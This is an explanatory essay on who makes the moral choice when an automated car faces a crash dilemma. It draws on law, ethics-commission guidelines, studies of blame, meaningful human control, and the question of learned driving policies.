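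Letting users give up only their own safety could meet the objection. The dial would run from impartial to altruist, with no egoist half. Millar's elderly driver could still choose to save the child, and the car would not need the child's consent to protect her. This is a coherent version of advance permission for someone travelling alone. Few people would probably choose it, since few of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian, and it would still not cover the cyclist in the street case.

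Defenders of a full dial can reply that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and that the law often excuses a driver who saves herself. But excusing a frightened person in an emergency does not mean permitting someone to plan the same act in advance. Contissa and colleagues themselves question whether the excuse would cover a user who valued her life 99 times as much as a stranger's. With that setting, her car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare her a 2 per cent risk of death.

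A more promising reply is that pedestrians might accept a rule that lowers everybody's risk. Most people are sometimes in a car and sometimes on foot, and they don't know where they will be when a crash happens. But this supports a public rule rather than one that each user sets for herself. In a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair likewise argue that "we the people" have to decide whom cars should save. Bracanović would still object that a majority can be wrong, and he prefers cars with no rule for choosing one life over another.

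### What can users set today?

No car on sale is known to offer a crash-ethics setting. During a dispute in about 2016 over whether Mercedes cars would put their occupants first, their maker, Daimler, denied having made any such decision. According to the German car site Autohub, the company said that neither programmers nor automated systems should weigh human lives against each other, and that German law did not permit it. The UN limits on emergency swerves at Level 3 and the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics would also leave few choices for such a setting to control.

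Drivers can, however, set preferences for ordinary driving. In October 2025 Tesla's Full Self-Driving system gained a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the gentler profiles. The same year, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto introduced a driver-assistance system that accepts spoken requests, such as to speed up or slow down. It uses a model that combines vision, language and driving.

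In 2024, engineers at Purdue University reported tests of an automated car that allowed passengers to make such requests indirectly. A large language model interpreted remarks such as "I'm in a hurry" and adjusted the driving. Processing a request took 1.6 seconds on average. That is acceptable for a comfort preference but longer than the 0.93 seconds available in the street case, so passengers would also have to give these spoken instructions before the emergency.

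These preferences can change who gets hurt, even though they aren't about whom to hit. The car in the street case would have had 1.22 seconds before it had to brake if it had been travelling at 45 km/h instead of 50, and 0.68 seconds at 55 km/h. A user who asks her car to hurry has therefore accepted a greater risk on the pedestrian's behalf, probably without thinking of it as a moral choice. Unlike a crash setting, her request affects every journey, and speed limits already restrict how fast she can ask the car to go.

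## If no one can be asked, who makes the moral choice?

In the street case, no user setting tells the car whether to swerve towards the cyclist, and nobody can give a considered answer in the 0.93 seconds before it must brake. The car will brake, swerve or carry on all the same. It is tempting to conclude that the car makes the moral choice, by an argument in three steps:

1. The crash leaves too little time to consult anyone.
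2. The automated driving system must therefore act alone.
3. The moral choice is therefore the system's.

The first step holds for most sudden emergencies at town speeds, though a loaded truck or a car on ice may have several seconds. The second follows from it, since a car that waits for an answer keeps moving towards the pedestrian. The third does not follow, because one party can choose a policy and another can carry it out much later. When a fire alarm sounds, many lifts return to the ground floor without asking the people inside. The engineer who designed such a lift, not the lift itself, weighed the passengers' safety against their convenience.

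### What the programmer settles and what the car settles

Goodall comes close to the third step when he writes that the vehicle is "by default" responsible for the decision. But in the same chapter he assigns the decision about acceptable risk to "the vehicle (or the programmer in advance)". In his companion paper, he counts the delay between programming and crash as a major disadvantage of automated cars, because a human driver can decide how to crash in the moment, whereas the car follows logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier.

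Still, the programmer has never seen this pedestrian or this cyclist, and only the car's computer has the facts. A formula in the companion paper helps to show how the work divides. For each manoeuvre X, the car adds up the possible outcomes x:

f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

P(x | X) is the probability of outcome x if the car chooses manoeuvre X, and s(x) is the severity of that outcome, expressed as a number. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity and adds the results. It then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total.

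In Goodall's example, a car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, which works only in the unlikely event that the bus corrects its course. The table adds invented figures. A severe crash counts as 10 for each vehicle involved, and the bus has a 10 per cent chance of correcting its course.

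| Manoeuvre | Result | Total if a moderate crash counts as 4 per vehicle | Total if it counts as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | Severe crash, one vehicle | 10 | 10 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate crash, two vehicles | 8 | 12 |
| Squeeze past | 90% chance of a severe crash, two vehicles | 18 | 18 |

The car hits the bus with the first set of severities and drives off the bridge with the second, although the sensor readings are identical. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally. The computer estimates the probabilities during the emergency, but people set the severities beforehand. Those people make the moral choice, even though they don't know whom it will affect.

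### Why designers cannot plead panic

A driver startled by a small animal may swerve into oncoming traffic and kill a family. Lin thinks prosecutors would probably not charge her, because she acted in a split second without malice or forethought. Programmers and manufacturers lack this "sanctuary of reasonable instincts", since they make their decisions without an urgent deadline. They also cannot solve the problem by programming the car to minimise harm. The car might then steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet and away from one without, penalising the first for being careful. Lin compares such programming to a targeting algorithm.

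German criminal law treats drivers in emergencies much as Lin describes, but it does not make their actions lawful. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (2023), a driver who steers into a crowd to avoid a deadly obstacle acts illegally, but the courts would not punish him for manslaughter because he would otherwise have had to sacrifice himself. The driver of a full school bus has no right to run over a pedestrian on the pavement to save the people on board, but a court may excuse him. Most drivers in real emergencies react by reflex, and prosecution is unlikely unless their own negligence created the emergency.

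In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, Santoni de Sio (2017) asks whether English and American law could protect a programmer who instructs a car in advance to harm someone. A defendant who pleads necessity says that she broke the law to avoid something worse. Some courts treat necessity as an excuse, meaning that the act was wrong but fear overwhelmed her will. Others treat it as a justification, meaning that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. The excuse cannot cover a programmer at a desk, because she is not overwhelmed by fear. If necessity were only an excuse, nobody could lawfully instruct a car in advance to harm anyone.

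But judges have sometimes allowed a planned killing. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a companion, on the principle that nobody may take an innocent life. In 2000 the Court of Appeal authorised surgeons to separate conjoined twins, which was certain to kill one of them, because both would otherwise have died within months. Santoni de Sio identifies three features of the second case:

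- The twin who died was, without meaning to, the one endangering the other.
- She would have died soon in any event.
- A court had given permission after hearing experts.

A swerve towards the cyclist in the street case has none of these features. The cyclist endangers nobody, she would survive if the car did not swerve, and no judge has considered her case. To find a crash that resembles the twins' case, Santoni de Sio has to imagine six vehicles about to fall from a bridge, where five survive if the car rams the sixth over the edge. He concludes that manufacturers could not easily justify programming cars to target bystanders.

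Coca-Vila (2017), in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, agrees that programming in advance rules out the defence of an instinctive reaction. Courts can excuse a human driver after a crash without ever saying what she should have done, but a car needs instructions beforehand, so someone has to decide what it should do. This applies even to braking. In one of Coca-Vila's test cases, a pedestrian carelessly steps out in front of a car while a motorcyclist is following too closely behind it. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist dies, and if it does not, the pedestrian dies.

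Coca-Vila thinks the programmer's position is in one respect easier to defend than that of the shipwrecked sailor in an ancient thought experiment, who kills the man sharing his plank. The programmer sets a general pattern for a situation that may never arise and, unlike the sailor, doesn't know who the victim would be. Santoni de Sio finds a similar point less helpful. A programmer might argue that she never intended to kill any particular person, but at best this would spare her a murder conviction, and a court could still convict her of manslaughter.

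### Could the user be responsible instead?

The law could instead require the user to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, accept such a duty only if users can actually prevent crashes. If people typically cannot, a state that convicts a user of causing a death by inattention makes a false public statement about that user. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this defamation and consider it especially serious when it comes from the state.

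They doubt that people could stay alert enough to intervene. German cars had one injury crash for about every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. At 15,000 kilometres a year, a driver would take 97 years to cover that distance, and a safer automated car would give her even less practice. Her interventions might also cause crashes that the car would have avoided. They therefore regard a duty to intervene as a temporary arrangement while the technology is still developing.

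Afterwards, they would have all users share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, because everyone who uses such a car imposes a similar risk on others. They reject blaming whoever happens to be in the car that crashes, since that person did nothing different from other users. This is a fair way to pay victims, but it doesn't settle who should choose the policy that the cars follow. A user may have to help compensate victims without having had any say in whether her car would brake or swerve.

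### Who gets the blame?

Public opinion does not necessarily follow these principles. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2019) described imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary and a secondary driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

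The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* quotes one of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, who suspects that courts would also tend to absolve the technology and therefore its manufacturer. He suggests that regulators may need to set safety rules to correct this. The participants read short stories, though, and a jury that had heard weeks of technical evidence might judge differently.

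The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little real control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its maker. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. The operator in Tempe partly fits this description. She had neglected her job, but she was the only person prosecutors charged, although Uber had designed the one-second delay and cut the crew to one.

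A car that asked permission could create a moral crumple zone. If it brakes in its lane without asking and hits the pedestrian, people who think this was a mistake can blame only the car and its maker. But suppose it asks "Swerve left?", the driver says yes without having seen the cyclist, and the cyclist dies. The car and the driver have then both made a mistake. If the results of Awad and colleagues carry over to this case, which they did not test, the manufacturer would get less blame, even though the driver had no real chance to choose well. Regulators should therefore be suspicious of a last-second question even if it does not delay the braking.

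Manufacturers have taken different positions on who is responsible for a crash. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) compares two crashes from 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars collided with a bus. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer and the car's driver died, Tesla emphasised that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". Both companies promised to update their software to handle similar situations better. Customers could not have made those updates themselves, so the makers had at least part of the control in both cases.

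### Human control without a question

Many people feel that a machine should never make a life-and-death decision without human control. This demand is best known from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments call for "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a system can be under such control without a person present at the moment of action. A person's presence also isn't enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. A driver who approves a swerve within half a second is in much the same position.

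They propose two conditions instead. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those facts were different in a way that mattered morally, the system would behave differently. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. We judge a drunk driver similarly. He may be incapable of responsible action when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink.

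An engineer can test for tracking in the street case by changing one fact at a time. If the left lane is empty and braking will not be enough, the car should steer around the pedestrian. If the cyclist is in that lane, the car should not treat it as empty. If the object in the road is a plastic bag and a lorry is close behind, the car should not brake hard. A car that passes all three tests may still be responding to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. Similarly, a car could learn to stop for people on marked crossings but fail to stop when somebody steps out from behind a van.

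Tracing requires someone at the company who knows that the car will brake in its lane when it cannot avoid a collision and that a pedestrian may die as a result, and who accepts that she must answer for it. Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. In a military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, so nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. The same thing can happen with driver assistance if engineers rely on the driver to compensate for the system's weaknesses and she doesn't know what they are.

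If both conditions hold, people control what the car does in the street case even though nobody says anything during the emergency. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) distinguishes this kind of control, which depends on how well the machine's behaviour matches people's reasons and goals, from control in ordinary engineering, which depends mainly on a causal link between operator and machine.

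This account doesn't specify what the car should do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad aims, and they leave open whose reasons it should track. The pedestrian, the cyclist, the passenger and the manufacturer may want different things. For traffic, they suggest tracking the rules society sets through public authorities and some unwritten conventions of the road, and giving less weight to individual drivers' interpretations of those norms.

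### Who may set the rules?

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed fourteen people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired the group, which included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), concluded that responsibility shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators, and to the bodies that make policy, legal and infrastructure decisions. It called for public guidance on how to program cars, reviewed by an independent body.

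The commission was wary of letting programmers choose between lives. Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. A human driver would choose whether to risk her own death. A programmer might make the choice that most people consider right, but for the person in the car it would remain an "external decision".

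The commission therefore concludes that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Courts judge a driver's emergency decision in hindsight, considering its special circumstances, and the commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgements into general rules beforehand. Coca-Vila starts from the same difference between hindsight and advance planning but concludes that legislators must provide clear rules. His argument is stronger, because a car without a special rule for dilemmas still follows some rule, such as always braking in its lane, and that rule also determines who gets hit.

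The commission does allow some moral choices to be programmed. Cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, and they must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition. A general policy of reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable if it lowers the risk for every road user equally. The commission compares this to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people whom nobody can yet identify. It still refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, and its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger.

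None of this settles the choice between the pedestrian and the cyclist, since each is one person. The commission adds that parties who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved, but it is unclear whether a cyclist counts as involved. The German statute that followed does not resolve this either.

Three years later, in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an independent group of fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission instead treated a dilemma as an extreme case of the risk management that a car carries out all the time. It is hard to identify exactly when ordinary risk becomes a dilemma, and the car will be uncertain about the outcomes. The experts therefore ask how the car behaved throughout the sequence that led to the crash, rather than specifying whom it should hit. By default, they consider what it does in the dilemma acceptable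 if it complied with their principles all along and could not reasonably have prevented the situation.

In the street case, an investigator would look back several seconds before the final choice and ask why the car was passing a parked van at 50 km/h on a wet street when its sensors could not detect what was behind the van. If careful driving required a lower speed, a fair choice in the last second does not make up for the earlier mistake.

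The European experts want the public to take part in setting these principles. They also recommend recording dilemmas and reviewing them so that developers can improve the software. They would involve a person in some decisions to break a traffic rule, such as mounting a kerb to let an ambulance pass, but only if that person has enough time and information to decide responsibly. After a crash, they want the rules on culpability to prevent both impunity and scapegoating.

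### Are such dilemmas too rare to matter?

In 2012, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith used a version of the trolley problem to argue that engineers should not assume there is always one right choice. By 2015, when he wrote *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* for Robohub, he thought the subject had been overhyped. Journalists, regulators and academics had asked him "who to kill" more often than any other question. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, and Smith thinks the fundamental question is how safe automated cars must be before they go on sale.

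Smith gives three reasons for paying less attention to dilemmas. First, human mistakes such as speeding, drinking and texting contribute to most crashes, so a car that drives carefully will rarely have to choose between victims. Second, when it does, it will lack information about how many people are in the next vehicle or how badly a collision would hurt them, so even a well-considered policy could go wrong. Third, automatic braking is already saving lives, although it too could face such a choice. Smith would give cars a few weighted rules, such as to slow down, avoid people, avoid obstacles and stay in the lane, and accept that these will sometimes fail.

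The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also thinks the trolley problem directs attention to the wrong cases. He points to everyday situations that every automated car must handle repeatedly, such as approaching a crossing with poor visibility or turning across oncoming traffic.

Goodall thinks perhaps the strongest argument against his field is that the overall benefits of automated cars outweigh any harm from an unethical one, so more people will die if research delays safer cars. One of his replies, which he takes from Lin, is that automated cars could reduce total deaths but also change who dies. If they saved many car occupants but killed more cyclists, society might not accept the result. He also points out that drivers already make ethical decisions when they speed, or when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room.

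A calculation for the street case supports him. Suppose a pedestrian appears 25 metres ahead on a dry road and the car begins to brake 1.2 seconds later. If the car was travelling at 50 km/h, it is still moving at 28 km/h when it hits her, but if it was travelling at 40 km/h, it stops almost four metres short of her. Driving at the lower speed adds 18 seconds per kilometre for everyone in the car and everyone queuing behind it. Whoever sets the car's speed past parked vehicles therefore decides how much to delay other people for a pedestrian's safety.

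Spacing is an even closer parallel to the swerve. As the car passes the van, it can move left to leave room for anyone who steps out, but this brings it nearer to the oncoming cyclist. The trade-off is the same, with small risks instead of near-certain injury, and cars face it on every street with parked vehicles. The European experts propose that researchers judge such choices by comparing each group's share of deaths and injuries with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffered a disproportionate share of the harm, manufacturers might have to program cars to slow down or leave more space near them, as long as this did not increase the total harm to another group.

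The sceptics are probably right that designers should spend little effort on the last second before a crash. Goodall is right that somebody must still decide how to share out the risk, and Smith's own list partly does so by putting people before obstacles. But decisions about speed and spacing don't have to be made in a split second. A regulator can publish a proposal, collect crash figures, hear from cyclists and pedestrians, and change the rule if it works badly.

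### Who chose, if the car learned from data?

So far, the argument has assumed that somebody wrote a rule or a table of severities. Some newer systems use a neural network that learned to drive from examples, so an engineer may be unable to find any line of code that makes the car brake for the pedestrian instead of swerving. The European experts call a system a "black box" if it is so complex and opaque that nobody can trace the reason for a particular decision. The third step of the opening argument looks stronger for such systems, because no person seems to have chosen the policy.

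Who makes the moral choice depends partly on how the network learned. In reinforcement learning, the network practises in simulation, gaining points for progress and losing points for collisions. The developers decide how many points it loses for hitting a pedestrian, a cyclist or a wall, and these penalties serve the same purpose as the severities in Goodall's formula. If the penalty for hitting a person is only twice the penalty for hitting a wall, the developers have made a moral choice, whether or not they thought of it as one.

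In imitation learning, developers adjust the network until its steering and braking match those of human drivers in recorded traffic as closely as possible. Nobody sets a penalty for hitting a cyclist, but the developers choose whose driving to record, which recordings to discard and how much weight to give rare events. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few unavoidable crashes, so in the street case the network must extrapolate from much less serious situations. Its response might be sensible, or it might depend on an irrelevant detail, as when an image classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them.

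Copying human drivers also brings back the problem of panic. Suppose one driver in five in the recordings swerved towards oncoming traffic when somebody stepped out. A network that imitated them closely might do the same in similar conditions. A court could excuse each of those drivers for reacting by reflex, but the car has no reflexes, and the company had months to examine what it had copied. Coca-Vila rejects letting cars program themselves by learning from human driving, arguing that a car should resolve a conflict as fairly as possible and that people often behave irrationally.

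Human supervision during the drive would not solve this problem. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) warns that involving a person does not guarantee that she will be effective, particularly when she has to supervise a system that works far faster than people can. Developers have a better opportunity before release, when they can run the street case thousands of times in simulation, varying the distances, the speeds and the cyclist's position, and count how often the car swerves towards her. They can do this without understanding every connection in the network.

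If developers find in testing that the car swerves in 3 per cent of runs and release it anyway, they have accepted that behaviour, just as if they had written the rule themselves. If they never run the test, they have chosen not to know, which is hard to excuse when the test is cheap and the danger is obvious. A responsibility gap remains for behaviour that careful testing could not have revealed. Nobody chose that behaviour, but this does not mean the car made a moral choice, just as a tyre makes no choice when it bursts because of a flaw that no inspection could have found.

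The German commission would allow self-learning systems only if they make traffic safer, meet the safety requirements and do not undermine its other rules. It also recommends that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios, from which regulators could develop common standards and acceptance tests. The test results could have a formal role under the draft UN regulation on automated driving, which relies heavily on the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. If the catalogue included the street case, a manufacturer would have to report what its car does in that situation, and the officials who approved the car would share responsibility for what it does.
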